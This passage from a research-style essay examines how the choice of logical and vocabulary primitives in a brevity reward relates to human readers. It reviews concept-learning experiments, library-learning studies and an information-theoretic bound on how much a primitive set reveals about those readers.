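Operators from one collection also work on the other, which Balogh sees as a sign of universality. When he applied the GLUCOSE operators to ATOMIC, they accounted for every event at 35.7 bits per event, compared with 35.0 for ATOMIC's own operators. But the four general operators also account for every event at 35.7 bits, so on these figures the borrowed operators saved nothing. On GLUCOSE, the general operators needed 33.6 bits per event, the ATOMIC operators 33.1 and GLUCOSE's own operators 32.2, so the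 ATOMIC operators saved about a third as much as GLUCOSE's own.

Because people supplied the data, patterns in ATOMIC could come from the events themselves, from what people think worth mentioning, or from the questions on the crowd workers' form. These asked what people would want, how they would feel and how others would describe them. Balogh converted the answers into facts labelled "wants", "feels" and "is", which became the three most common operators. He also converted GLUCOSE into the same kinds of facts, so some overlap between the two collections is unsurprising. A better test of whether the world favours these primitives would start from recordings of events that nobody had described in words.

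Human sources might help a designer who wants readable output, because a vocabulary that compresses people's descriptions may well suit human readers. But that vocabulary would carry information about people, and choosing sources because they resemble what readers know is itself a judgement about readers.

### Primitives chosen for other reasons

Designers don't always choose primitives with readers in mind. A chip designer who uses only *nand* is thinking about hardware. Designers of programs that search for proofs often use Horn clauses (if-then rules with at most one conclusion) because computers can reason with them quickly, even though the rules match human concept learning poorly.

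Tradition and economy, rather than ease of reading, explain other choices. Set theorists can build most of mathematics from the single relation "is a member of", and they value having so few basic terms. But definitions written out in full can be very long. In 2002 the logician Adrian Mathias calculated that defining the number 1 without abbreviations takes more than four trillion symbols in the formal system of Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians.

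So designers don't always choose primitives by what they think readers find simple. But anyone who rewards short output as readable relies on shorter output being simpler for readers, perhaps without having thought about it. This is true even if they borrowed their vocabulary from a proof-search program.

People can rely on an assumption without believing it. A driver who crosses a bridge relies on its strength but may have no opinion about it. Likewise, designers who inherit a vocabulary may have no view about whether readers find its primitives simple. The argument therefore has to settle for a weaker conclusion, that using a primitive set to reward readability presupposes something about readers but only sometimes states what a designer believes.

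Traditional vocabularies are an intermediate case. Generations of mathematicians have dropped notation they found awkward, so what remains probably suits mathematicians better than a random list would. A designer who adopts it benefits from many people's judgements about what is easy to read. But those judgements reflect what mathematicians find easy, and may be wrong for an engineer who has to approve a design.

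### Whose sense of simplicity?

Even a designer who chooses each primitive by how simple it seems may be considering only what is simple to them. A specialist who finds "eigenvector" obvious might give it a short code without considering whether the inspector reading the output knows the word.

Designers with different reasons may produce the same list. One way to tell whether a word's short code expresses a belief about readers is to ask what the designer would do on learning that readers struggle with the word. A designer who would lengthen the code was using personal intuition as evidence about readers, so the original code expressed a belief about them, whereas a designer who would leave it alone was expressing a personal taste.

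A short code can also mean that the designer expects a term to come up often. Compression programs give common symbols short codes, however hard those symbols are to understand. As Sterkenburg notes, description lengths correspond to probabilities, with shorter descriptions for more probable things. In the simplest case, a code of 3 bits corresponds to a probability of 1/8. A list of lengths could therefore reflect what the designer expects to find in the domain. In a report on robot arms, "Jacobian" (a table of rates of change) might deserve a short code because it is frequent and a long one because it is difficult. A single code length can't represent both, so a reward that treats length as difficulty will be wrong about difficulty when the code was fitted to frequency.

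### Words for snow

According to a rival view, a language records facts about the world more than facts about its speakers. The philosopher Jon Williamson defended a version of this view in *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010), arguing that people should fit their degrees of belief to the evidence and otherwise spread them as evenly as possible over the basic possibilities in their language.

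Under this rule, probabilities depend heavily on the choice of language. Häggström's *How objective is objective Bayesianism* works through Williamson's example of a doctor who knows only that the probability that a patient is ill lies between 10% and 40%. If the doctor's language has only the words "ill" and "healthy", an even spread would give each 50%, so "ill" gets the closest permitted value, 40%. If the language instead divides healthy people into those who could catch the disease and those who are immune, an even spread gives each of the three possibilities 33%. The probability that the patient is ill falls from 40% to 33%, although the doctor has learned nothing about the patient.

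Williamson answered that a language has evolved to be useful for describing the world, so it may be evidence of what the world is like. If a language has dozens of words for snow, we can infer something about where its speakers live. Vallinder (2012), in *Solomonoff Induction*, suggests that a defender of Solomonoff's method could borrow this answer and choose a reference language that gives short codes to the terms of a person's own language. A designer who gives short codes to readers' familiar words does almost the same thing, but Vallinder's version treats the short codes as information about the world.

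Häggström calls Williamson's argument feeble because the world also affects people's dreams and prejudices, which nobody should use in a calculation as if they were evidence. According to the Mathematical Association of America's review of Williamson's book, a person's language in his theory also varies with the context in which they are operating. For example, a skier and a road engineer in the same valley might want different words for the same snow.

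Both views can be right about a single list, and designers could separate the two influences by changing only the readers or only the subject. Suppose a company writes one vocabulary for the chip engineers who review its circuits and another for the safety inspectors who review the same ones. If the designers took equal care over both lists, the differences should mostly reflect their beliefs about the two groups. If the engineers then get a new vocabulary for radio antennas, most of the changes will reflect the new subject. A word such as "voltage", which might stay short on all three lists, is harder to explain, because it could be there either because the subjects require it or because all the readers know it.

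## Experiments that test primitive sets against human learners

A language built on *and*, *or* and *not* can express the same ideas as one built on *nand*, but the two are different models of how people think. If people find an idea harder when its shortest expression in their mental vocabulary is longer, then each set of primitives predicts which ideas people will learn quickly and which mistakes they will make along the way. Experiments can test these predictions. Researchers who run such experiments usually start from the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised in the 1970s and which holds that people think in an inner language with its own primitives and rules of combination.

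### Formula length and difficulty

Feldman (2000) asked whether concepts with longer logical formulas are harder to learn. Volunteers looked at drawings of amoebas that varied in two-valued features, such as the shape or size of the nucleus, and learned to identify the members of a species defined by a logical rule.

Feldman measured a rule's complexity by how many times its shortest formula in *and*, *or* and *not* mentions a feature. "Red and square, or red and not square" mentions features four times, but it means the same as "red", so its complexity is 1. "Red and square, or not red and not square" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4. The more complex a rule was, the harder volunteers found it. According to Szymanik's *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought*, this measure explains 50% of the variance in the data.

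That result was striking because most psychologists at the time explained concept learning without appealing to simplicity. Feldman pointed out in a 2003 review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, that the usual theory was that people store examples and avoid summarising them. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the finding important within its restricted domain but asked how far it would extend to other kinds of concept.

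Feldman's count depends on which connectives are allowed, though he described it as an "essentially universal" measure of a concept's intrinsic complexity. With *xor* available, "exactly one of red and square" would drop from 4 to 2, the same as "red or square". Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman made this point with the same pair of ideas in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016), and connected it to Nelson Goodman's "grue". They also saw that this dependence could be used to test which primitives people have. If people find "exactly one" harder than "or", that is evidence that *xor* isn't among their primitives.

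### Learning what "wudsy" means

Piantadosi and colleagues told people that "wudsy" was a word in an alien language and that they had to work out its meaning. Participants saw sets of one to five objects, each a circle, square or triangle in one of three colours and one of three sizes. They marked each object in a set as wudsy or not and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen while they went on to the next set. After each mistake they had to wait five seconds. They judged about 75 objects over 25 sets.

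The experimenters used 108 concepts. Some were Boolean, meaning they can be defined with *and*, *or* and *not*, such as "circle or blue". Others depended on the other objects in the set, such as "the same shape as a blue object". The experimenters recruited 1,596 people online, who completed an average of about four concepts each. Each concept had two fixed sequences of examples, and about 20 people worked through each sequence. Participants judged 78% of objects correctly, compared with 56% for someone guessing "yes" as often as it was correct. The hardest concepts may include some that no participant learned.

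Because participants answered after every set, the experimenters could plot a learning curve for each sequence, which dipped wherever the examples so far had led people to a wrong rule. Individuals tended to make mistakes until they found the rule and then get nearly everything right. The average curve climbs gradually only because people found the rule at different times, so a language that predicts the average doesn't necessarily describe any one person.

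The accuracies also roughly test the earlier predictions from the toy languages about "both", "not both", "exactly one" and "both or neither". "Circle and blue" covers one object in nine and "not both circle and blue" covers the other eight, so guessing "yes" at the right rate would score about 80% on either. People did better on "both", whereas a language whose only connective is *nand* predicts the opposite. Guessing would score about 51% on "circle or blue", "exactly one" and "both or neither". People found "circle or blue" the easiest of these and "both or neither" the hardest. With *and*, *or* and *not* as primitives, "or" takes three symbols and the other two ideas take eight, which fits "or" being the easiest. If *xor* were an ordinary primitive, "exactly one" would also take three symbols and should have been as easy as "or", but people found it harder.

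### Scoring a language by its predictions

Piantadosi and colleagues didn't rely on accuracies like these because people can score well on "the unique largest object" by learning the slightly different rule "one of the largest", and because some sequences of examples happen to be more informative than others. Participants wrote down what they thought the word meant, but many descriptions, such as "tallest", fitted more than one rule. So the researchers built a simulated learner, gave it each language in turn, and checked which version's answers best matched people's, object by object.

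The simulated learner weighs every rule *h* that the language can express:

P(*h* | labels seen) ∝ P(*h* | language) × P(labels seen | *h*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right favours short rules. To build a rule, the learner makes a series of choices, such as which connective to use and which feature comes next, and the probabilities of these choices multiply. If every choice had a probability of 1/4, a rule that takes three choices would start with a probability of 1/64, and one that takes eight would start with 1/65,536. The second factor favours rules that fit the examples. It allows for careless answers and gives recent examples more weight, because people forget.

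The researchers fitted the probabilities of the choices to people's answers on one of the two sequences for each concept. Higher probabilities correspond to shorter codes, so this in effect used the data to determine each primitive's description length. They then scored the learner on the other sequence by summing the logarithms of the probabilities it had given to people's answers. The score is negative, and closer to zero is better.

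The table gives the results for Boolean concepts. *Iff* means "both or neither", and *implies* means "if the one, then the other".

| Language | Score on held-out answers | Variance explained in individual answers | Variance explained in average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *and, or, not, implies, iff* | −16,297 | 88% | 60% |
| *and, or, not, iff* | −16,305 | 88% | 64% |
| Only *and*s of *or*s | −16,332 | 89% | 69% |
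| Only *or*s of *and*s | −16,344 | 89% | 66% |
| *and, or, not* | −16,427 | 87% | 70% |
| *and, or, not, implies* | −16,441 | 87% | 70% |
| Horn clauses | −16,482 | 87% | 65% |
| *nand* | −16,816 | 84% | 61% |
| *nor* | −16,860 | 85% | 58% |
| Richest set, no preference for short rules | −19,122 | 77% | 6% |
| No language, only similarity to earlier examples | −23,634 | 55% | 15% |

The richest set scored best. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was significantly better than *nand*, *nor* ("neither"), Horn clauses, and the set that adds only *implies* to *and*, *or* and *not*. It wasn't significantly better than the set with *iff* but no *implies*, the two languages that restrict how *and* and *or* combine, or the set with only *and*, *or* and *not*.

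Piantadosi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people probably have more connectives than *and*, *or* and *not*. They rely partly on repeated runs of the fitting program, in which the top four languages changed order but always stayed ahead of the rest. These runs show that the lead isn't an accident of the computation, but they all used the same answers to the same concepts, so they can't show that the lead would survive a new choice of concepts. The evidence against *nand* is much stronger than the evidence for *iff*.

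Adding *iff* to the usual connectives improved the score by 122 points, mostly through concepts that involve "exactly one". Yet the fitted probability of using *iff* was low, which means it has a long code. People seem to find "exactly one" easier than the eight-symbol expression would imply but harder than "or". A designer deciding how to treat *xor*, the negation of *iff*, therefore needs to consider its code length as well as whether to include it.

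The last column of the table is the most relevant to a reward for brevity, which depends on how hard an idea is rather than on how people will label each object. In that column the ranking nearly disappears. The richest set explains 60% of the variance in average difficulty, *nand* explains 61%, and plain *and*, *or* and *not* explain 70%. With only a few dozen Boolean concepts, gaps of this size may mean nothing. The learner without a preference for short rules explains 6%. So in this experiment, the preference for short rules mattered far more than which connectives, natural or not, were used to measure their length.

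An ordinary designer who used *nand* could not expect a result this good. The lengths in every language in the table were fitted to people's answers, which made up for some of the faults in the connectives. Both sequences for a concept also used the same rule, so the held-out answers tested the languages on new examples but not on new concepts. A vocabulary has to pass that harder test before anyone can call it predictive.

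### "Some", "every" and the choices made by hand

Most of the 108 concepts need quantifiers, which are words such as "some" and "every". To find out which quantifiers people use, Piantadosi and colleagues started with the richest Boolean set and comparisons such as "same shape as". They made sixteen languages by adding or leaving out each of four groups of primitives: "some" and "every"; "at most one"; exact counts of one, two and three; and quantifiers over properties, as in "there is a colour that all the objects have".

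The best primitive set contained "some", "every" and "at most one", and scored −79,023, significantly better than any other. Adding exact counts gave the second-best set, which scored −79,096. The richest Boolean set without quantifiers scored −81,845. Adding quantifiers over properties made the score worse whatever else the set contained. Based on this result, a designer might give "some object" a short code and "some colour such that" a longer one.

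The best language explained only 66% of the variance in individual answers, compared with 88% for Boolean concepts. Many of the quantified rules were so hard that people seem to have learned Boolean approximations instead. For example, instead of "blue, and another object has the same shape", someone might just learn "blue", which is right most of the time in a crowded set. Such concepts provide little evidence about which quantifiers people have, and the advantage of the best language comes from the relatively few quantified concepts that people did learn.

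Piantadosi and colleagues chose the perceptual features (shape, colour and size) by hand, gave every language the same ones, and compared only the logical words that connect them. They also picked the 108 concepts because they found them interesting, and they warn that these may not be typical of human concepts. People might use other primitives in a different task or after suitable priming. The researchers add that anyone can understand *nand* once it is explained, so the results show which ideas come naturally to people learning from examples but don't establish what people are able to think.

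These experiments measured only how hard it is to discover a rule from examples, which may differ from how hard it is for a reader of a technical report to understand a rule that is stated. An idea that is hard to guess may be easy to follow once someone explains it. The two kinds of difficulty are probably related, since "both or neither" causes trouble in either case.

### Can behaviour reveal which primitives people use?

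These experiments assume that a person's primitives leave a recognisable trace in what the person learns and gets wrong. Carcassi points out in *Simple Languages of Thought can be Recovered from Learning Data* that researchers had generally taken this for granted. Carcassi and Szymanik (2023) checked it by simulation in *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*. They created artificial learners with known primitives, ran them through experiments, and had a simulated experimenter try to infer the primitives from the learners' answers.

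The learners worked with objects that had four yes-or-no properties, which allows 2⁴ = 16 different objects. Since a category can include or exclude each object, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible categories. The candidates were 358 sets of connectives, each able to express all of these categories.

In one design, Carcassi and Szymanik simulated learners who saw some members of a category and judged whether the remaining objects belonged to it. They varied the number of examples (1, 5, 10 or 15), the number of participants (six values from 1 to 250) and the strength of the learners' preference for short formulas (three levels). They ran every combination for every language, for a total of 25,776 experiments, and measured how uncertain the experimenter remained after each about which language was right.

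Languages were easier to recover when there were more participants, when learners more strongly preferred short formulas, and when the languages had fewer connectives. The preference matters because a learner who doesn't care about length behaves much the same whatever the primitives are.

In another design, learners judged all 16 objects one at a time and were told after each whether they were right, much as in the wudsy task. The experimenter stopped after 250 participants or once 95% confident of one language. When the preference for short formulas was strong, the experimenter identified most of the languages and seldom settled on a wrong one. Choosing the most informative object at each step didn't help.

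Carcassi and Szymanik conclude that experimenters could in principle recover the vast majority of these languages, but that success depends crucially on the experimental design. Szymanik expects recovery to be much harder with real people. The simulations gave the experimenter three things that researchers who study people have to guess: a list of 358 languages that included the true one, the features the learners used, and how the learners turned a language into answers. The best-scoring sets in the wudsy experiment also have four or five connectives, and large sets were harder to identify in the simulations. That may be partly why the answers of real participants couldn't separate the top candidates.

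If experiments can't distinguish two lists of primitives, the lists predict almost the same behaviour in the conditions tested, so it hardly matters which one a designer uses in a reward, at least for ideas like those tested. The choice becomes a problem when the lists agree on the tested ideas but disagree on the longer and stranger ones that a capable system produces.

### Learning a new primitive in twenty minutes

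Even a correctly identified primitive set may not stay correct. In *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought*, Tano, Romano and colleagues (2018) trained one group of people on concepts that have short descriptions only if *xor* is a primitive, and another group on concepts that have short descriptions without it. Both groups then took the same test.

Participants saw 16 objects containing different combinations of four coloured lights, with bold borders around those that belonged to the category. The objects then changed places, and participants clicked on the members, repeating this until they made no mistakes. Tano and colleagues measured difficulty by the total time this took. They analysed data from 44 people, 23 in the *xor* group and 21 in the control group, after leaving out 11 who didn't finish or admitted to copying down answers.

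The *xor* group trained on "exactly one of two lights" and "an odd number of three lights". The shortest formula for the second rule has 5 symbols with *xor* and 19 without it, counting a negated light as one symbol. The control group trained on combinations of *and* and *or* that take 3 or 5 symbols whether or not *xor* is available.

| Test idea | Symbols without *xor* | Symbols with *xor* | *Xor* group | Control group |
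|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light A, and exactly one of B and C | 9 | 5 | 111 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Light A, and at least one of B and C | 5 | 5 | 143 seconds | 76 seconds |

The *xor* group learned the "exactly one" idea in about half the time the control group needed, but took almost twice as long to learn the "at least one" idea. Both differences were statistically significant. Practice at hard puzzles in general can't explain this pattern, because it would have helped the *xor* group with both ideas. Each puzzle also used different lights, so neither group could have gained by watching one colour.

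Tano and colleagues argue that people compile an expression they use often into a new symbol. In their model, the learner becomes more likely to adopt *xor* the more it would have shortened the descriptions of the ideas seen so far. A more modest explanation is that people try whatever kind of rule worked last time. The session took about 21 minutes, which is too short to tell whether any change was permanent. On either explanation, the order of difficulty reversed. A designer who measured these people before the session would have ranked "at least one" as the simpler idea, but that ranking would no longer have held for the *xor* group half an hour later.

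People who read reports written in a fixed vocabulary would get far more than 21 minutes of practice with it. They could get used to an odd term that appears repeatedly, so some of a designer's mistakes could matter less over time. With that much practice, a list that suited newcomers could also become a poor guide to what experienced inspectors find hard.

### Shortcuts for tasks that have not come yet

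People also choose which shortcuts to form. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) studied this with puzzles in which participants built black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid. Participants started with a handful of simple shapes and seven operations, such as adding two patterns together or reflecting one. They could save anything they had built as a "helper" and use it like an original shape in later puzzles, which is a manual form of library learning.

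Library-learning programs usually compress past solutions by choosing the helpers that would have saved the most work so far. The saving from a helper is its size multiplied by the number of solutions that contain it, so a helper made of four primitives that appears in three solutions saves 12. Hernandez Cano and colleagues suspected that people instead compress future solutions, keeping the helpers they expect to need.

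Two groups of 30 people worked on different series of pattern puzzles. One series had 14 patterns, each extending an earlier one, so the best helpers for past puzzles were also good for later ones. The other had 16 patterns in groups of four. The four patterns in each group shared a hidden piece, but none was a convenient starting point for another. Someone who noticed the piece early could use it for the rest of the group.

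Nearly everyone saved helpers, averaging slightly more than one per puzzle. In the series that extended earlier patterns, people used an average of 3.9 steps, while a solution using only the original shapes needed 8.6. In the grouped series, they used 4.5 instead of 9.6. The number of steps stayed about the same even as the patterns grew more complex.

The researchers compared libraries by how much each would shorten the solutions to the whole series, including puzzles still to come. In the series that extended earlier patterns, people's helpers and those of a program that compressed past solutions came close to the best possible choice. In the grouped series, people's helpers stayed close to the best choice, but the program's were worse, as were those of GPT-5.2, a large language model that wrote its own helpers as code.

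The human library in this comparison was pooled. At each puzzle, the researchers took the helpers that participants had created most often, to filter out accidents and experiments with the interface. Individual libraries differed, and a vote among 30 people may well choose better than a typical participant. Hernandez Cano and colleagues also didn't build a program that predicts future puzzles, so the case that people look ahead rests on the failure of the alternatives they tried. That failure is reasonable evidence that people do something other than compress the past, but weaker evidence about what they do.

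It does count against one easy way of building a vocabulary, which is to run a compression program over a company's old reports and adopt whatever phrases the program finds, as Balogh did with descriptions of everyday events. Engineers about to start on a new kind of bridge may already be forming shortcuts for it that the old reports won't contain.

### Predicting people without chosen primitives

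Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, later used the wudsy data to test a very different kind of model. They turned the objects into phrases such as "medium blue rectangle" and asked large language models to label them. These models had learned to predict text and had not been given a list of logical primitives or a preference for short rules.

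Several models did about as well as people. Gemma-7B, a small model whose parameters are public, labelled 79.5% of objects correctly, compared with 77.4% for human participants. To see whether it could also reproduce human mistakes, Loo and colleagues trained it further on people's answers to one sequence for each rule, the same data used to set the lengths in the earlier study. On the other sequences, it explained 84.8% of the variance in people's answers, significantly more than the simulated learner with the best list of quantifiers. When they trained it on the correct labels instead, it became more accurate than people but explained only 57.6% of the variance, so the closer fit to people's answers wasn't a by-product of getting the rules right.

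Further training adjusted about 2% of the model's parameters, or more than a hundred million, while the best language with quantifiers had only 41. Because the model might have memorised how people respond to each rule, Loo and colleagues withheld 20 rules from training. The model predicted people's answers to these rules about as well as when it had trained on them. But the withheld rules recombined parts of rules it had seen. One of them, "exactly one of circle and not blue", covers the same objects as a rule it had trained on, "both or neither of circle and blue". On two new rules about whether a shape has the majority or the minority colour, training on the other rules made almost no difference.

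A model trained in this way is a learned reader model, which designers of a brevity reward want to avoid using. In this task it predicts people better than hand-picked primitives do. The comparison suggests how much accuracy the designers lose by avoiding it, but it covers only coloured shapes and uses a language model that is small and old by 2026 standards.

Loo and colleagues also question whether people prefer short rules as strongly as the earlier work implies. They asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. Its labels matched its stated rule 96% of the time for Boolean concepts, and the rules were often long strings of features with exceptions. It never found a good approximation to any of the three "exactly one" rules. Since GPT-4 labelled objects about as accurately as people did, people may also think in long strings of features and exceptions, and may not use *xor* at all.

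This is speculation about people, because nobody has managed to extract their rules in a usable form. It is also hard to reconcile with the 6% of variance in difficulty that the simulated learner explained without its preference for short rules. But formula length can predict difficulty even if people have no formulas in their heads. Szymanik reports that artificial neural networks, which have no built-in logic, also tend to need more effort to learn categories with longer formulas. A brevity reward can work without a correct theory of why length tracks difficulty, as long as it does.

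### How good an untested guess is likely to be

Feldman's measure is the nearest thing in this literature to a designer's guess. He took the usual connectives and counted every feature equally, without adjusting any lengths to his volunteers, and explained about half of the variance. That corresponds to a correlation of *r* = √0.5 ≈ 0.71 between length and difficulty. If both roughly follow a bell curve, the longer of two randomly chosen ideas is the harder one with probability

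1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π = 0.75

Random guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. By the same formula, the languages from the wudsy experiment that explain 60% to 70% of the variance in difficulty would order 78% to 82% of pairs correctly, though fitted lengths gave them an advantage.

A sensible guess about logical words is therefore likely to be a usable but crude model of readers. It should be right about large differences. A designer who keeps *and*, *or*, *not*, "some" and "every" short is unlikely to do much better by worrying about *implies*. The guess will be much less reliable when a reward for brevity is used to choose between correct outputs of similar length.

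There is hardly any evidence about the rest of the vocabulary. The experimenters supplied the colours, shapes and sizes, which every participant already knew. But in a report on a bridge, most of the primitives would be words like "load" and "cantilever", and readers differ far more in whether they know those words than in whether they understand "or". None of the experiments on wudsy objects, coloured lights or grid patterns measured such differences.

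## How much a primitive set reveals about its readers

Even a designer who knew the readers perfectly could fit only a small part of that knowledge into a list of words and code lengths. Information theory sets an upper limit on how much information such a list can hold, and the limit is low for a short list.

### An upper bound in bits

Let R stand for the facts about the readers that could have been otherwise, such as which ideas they find simple. These facts shape the designer's beliefs D, the beliefs shape the primitive set V, and the set shapes the system's output O:

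R → D → V → O

Suppose that nothing else connects the readers with the output. Anyone who already knows the set then learns nothing more about the readers by studying the output. Write I(R;V) for the mutual information between readers and set, and I(R;O | V) for what the output adds for someone who already knows the set. There are two ways to count what the set and the output together reveal about the readers, depending on which comes first:

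I(R;V) + I(R;O | V) = I(R;O) + I(R;V | O)

The second term on the left is zero, because the output adds nothing. The second term on the right can't be negative. So I(R;O) is at most I(R;V), which is the data-processing inequality.

I(R;V) has a limit of its own, which is the entropy of the set, H(V). This is the average number of bits it takes to say which set the designer chose. Nobody can learn more from a choice than it takes to report the choice, so

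I(R;O) ≤ I(R;V) ≤ H(V)

The argument applies whether O stands for everything the system ever produces or for anything it computes internally, so even a very capable system can't extract more information about readers from the set than the designer put in.

The entropy is greatest when all the available sets are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose 10 primitives from 100 candidates, which comes to 44 bits. If the designer also gives each primitive one of four lengths, that adds at most 2 bits per primitive, or 20 bits. The true figure may be lower because Kraft's inequality rules out some combinations of lengths. The total is at most 64 bits, which is the space a computer uses to store eight letters of plain text.

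A reader model learned from 100,000 yes-or-no judgements can draw on up to 100,000 bits of information, more than 1,500 times as much as the list supplies, because each judgement supplies up to one bit.

| What people supply | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| 10 primitives chosen from 100 candidates | 44 bits |
| The same, with one of four lengths for each | 64 bits |
| 40 primitives chosen from a 50,000-word dictionary | 465 bits |
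| 41 fitted probabilities, each stored in 32 bits | 1,312 bits |
| 100,000 yes-or-no judgements | 100,000 bits |

The row with 41 probabilities corresponds to the best language with quantifiers in the wudsy experiment. All these figures are upper bounds. If readers answer "yes" 90% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.47 bits, and similar readers mostly give the same answers. Real primitive sets also reveal less than these upper bounds. For example, nearly every designer would include *and*, so its presence on a list reveals almost nothing about the readers.

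Mutual information is an average, however, and a surprising choice can carry more information than the average. If only one designer in a million would make "bleen" a primitive, that choice can carry about 20 bits.

The bound is also low only if the primitives are small. For example, a designer who can write new primitives as programs might add one called *clear* that runs a neural network fitted to readers' ratings. Its name is short, but its definition may take up millions of bits. Using the bound to argue that a set contains little about people therefore requires counting the definitions as well as the names.

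### What the designer believed

A primitive set reflects what its designer believes about readers, so it reveals the readers themselves only as far as those beliefs are right. Suppose a designer makes *xor* a primitive 90% of the time when they think readers find it simple, and 10% of the time when they don't. If each belief is equally likely, whether *xor* appears in the set gives 0.53 bits of information about what the designer believes. If the belief is right 90% of the time, the designer's choice matches what readers find simple in 82% of cases and gives only 0.32 bits about the readers. If the belief is right half the time, the choice gives no information about the readers, though it still gives 0.53 bits about the designer's belief.

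Someone who has only the list can't tell the designer's mistakes about readers from the designer's knowledge of them, because both appear as code lengths. A structural engineer will give "shear" a short code whether she has checked that everybody knows the word or only assumes it.

Containing more bits of information about readers doesn't necessarily make the list a better measure of readability. A designer who is always wrong about *xor* produces a list with as much information about readers as one who is always right, because anyone who knew about the habit could reverse every entry. A reward for brevity uses the lengths without this correction, so it would favour the wrong outputs.

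### When a few bits are enough

The bound assumes that the set is the only connection between readers and output, which is seldom true. A system can also learn about people from text they wrote, the wording of its task, and feedback. The feedback can be indirect, as when designers revise the set after seeing what the system produces.

Current AI agents are designed to use such routes. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants built on language models, describes how these assistants infer users' unstated preferences from behaviour patterns and contextual cues. The preferences include tone and reasoning style, which often stay the same from task to task.

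Part of the bound still holds despite these extra routes, since the set adds at most H(V) bits to whatever else the system knows. But a few bits can be very useful to a system that already knows about people. A system that can distinguish 1,000 kinds of audience needs only 10 bits to pick out one of them, and 33 bits are enough to number every living person separately. If the words "cantilever", "load" and "shear" have short codes, the readers are probably structural engineers. A system that had read years of engineers' discussions could then use what it had learned about how they argue and what they overlook.

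A puzzle in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) shows how much background knowledge can add to a small observation. Someone walks from Room 1 through Room 2 to Room 3, turns back to Room 2, and ends up at a Chinese restaurant. They couldn't see that the Japanese restaurant was closed until they reached Room 3. An observer can infer that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. Specifying a ranking of three restaurants takes only 2.6 bits, but to infer it the observer must also know that people walk towards what they want and can't see through walls. If the Japanese restaurant had been open, the same walk would not have fitted any strong ranking.

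Ellis (2023) gives an example with real data in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. He returned to the wudsy task with a model that used GPT-4 to generate rules in English, then scored them by how well they matched the examples and how natural they seemed. He fitted the naturalness measure to people's answers by adjusting 384 weights and a handful of other settings.

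With 100 proposals per set of examples, the model explained 81% of the variance in people's answers. It did somewhat better than a learner with 28 hand-picked primitives, even though that learner considered about 45,000 rules. GPT-4 on its own did much worse. A few hundred numbers were enough to bring the model close to human judgement only because it also relied on language models trained on human writing.

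Ellis also tested two new ideas, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour", on 16 new participants. People learned both quickly, as the model predicted, although they needed three sets of examples for the least common colour and the model predicted four. The learner with 28 primitives could make no prediction, because its language can't express either idea. The people who chose those primitives hadn't anticipated such ideas, so their list doesn't show how readers would learn them.

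The bound is most reassuring for the kind of system this design was meant for, one that its designers have kept away from human data. Even for such a system, the bound doesn't cover what the system can infer about all possible readers. A system given only physics and mathematics might infer that no finite reader will follow 17 million lines of Lean. That inference requires no bits of information about the actual readers, because it doesn't depend on who they are.

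### Patterns that people made

When a designer extends a set of primitives by library learning, the people who made the examples can also shape the set directly. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which this influence appears to have mattered more than the designers' own primitives.

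Kumar and colleagues began by collecting patterns that people expect to see. A participant saw a 4 × 4 board of red and white tiles with one tile hidden, and guessed its colour on the assumption that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the resulting board with a different tile hidden. After many rounds, the boards that came up most often were the ones people find natural. The researchers kept the 500 most frequent.

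For comparison, they made boards with similar statistics but no human choices. They trained a small neural network to guess a hidden tile from the other 15, which it did with over 99% accuracy on the human boards. Then they started from random boards and used the network's guesses in place of the participants'. The two kinds of board had similar numbers of red tiles, averaging 8.4 for the human boards and 7.4 for the machine-made ones.

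People and AI agents then played a game in which they had to uncover all the red tiles on a hidden board while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human boards. An agent that had trained for a million games only on human boards did better on the machine-made ones. It had presumably learned the statistics of the boards but not the simple rules that people see in them.

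Kumar and colleagues tried to correct this by training agents to play while also predicting a numerical summary of a description of the hidden board. People wrote some of the descriptions, using things like the names of shapes, and others were automatically generated lists of the row and column of each red tile.

The researchers also described the boards with programs that draw them. They wrote a language with six primitives for moving a pen around the grid: move forward, turn left, turn right, lift the pen, lower it, and run a side program and then return the pen to where it was. A program called DreamCoder searched for short programs that draw each human board. One version could use only the six primitives, while the other could also add new ones by library learning.

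The table compares the agents' results on new boards of both kinds. The value *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the agent were equally good at both.

| What the agent also had to predict | Where it did better | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made boards | below 0.0001 |
| The board itself | No significant difference | 0.25 |
| Automatic lists of coordinates | Machine-made boards | 0.0016 |
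| People's descriptions | Human boards | below 0.0001 |
| Programs with six primitives | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with library learning | Human boards | below 0.0001 |

Agents showed the human pattern only when trained on people's descriptions or on programs with library learning. Training on people's descriptions also made the agent worse than the original agent on machine-made boards, so the extra training hadn't simply improved its play overall.

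The library also matched people's sense of what is simple. Boards that people described briefly tended to have short programs when DreamCoder could use its library, but the correlation wasn't significant with the six primitives alone. One new primitive drew the figure that people called a "U shape".

Both versions of the programs used the same six primitives, so the primitives alone can't explain the difference. The library came from the human boards, which could carry far more information about people than the primitives could. A choice of 500 boards from the 65,536 possible ones can carry up to about 4,230 bits, while a choice of six primitives from 100 candidates can carry only about 30. Most of the information about people therefore probably came from the boards.

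But the boards alone weren't enough, since the original agent trained on them too and still played unlike people. Compression seems to have turned the boards' regularities into a form the agent could pick up. The six primitives may have helped, because a pen that moves and turns can draw a U shape in a few steps, and the shape would be harder to spot in a language of coordinates. The agent trained on programs without a library also did slightly better on human boards, though the difference could be chance.

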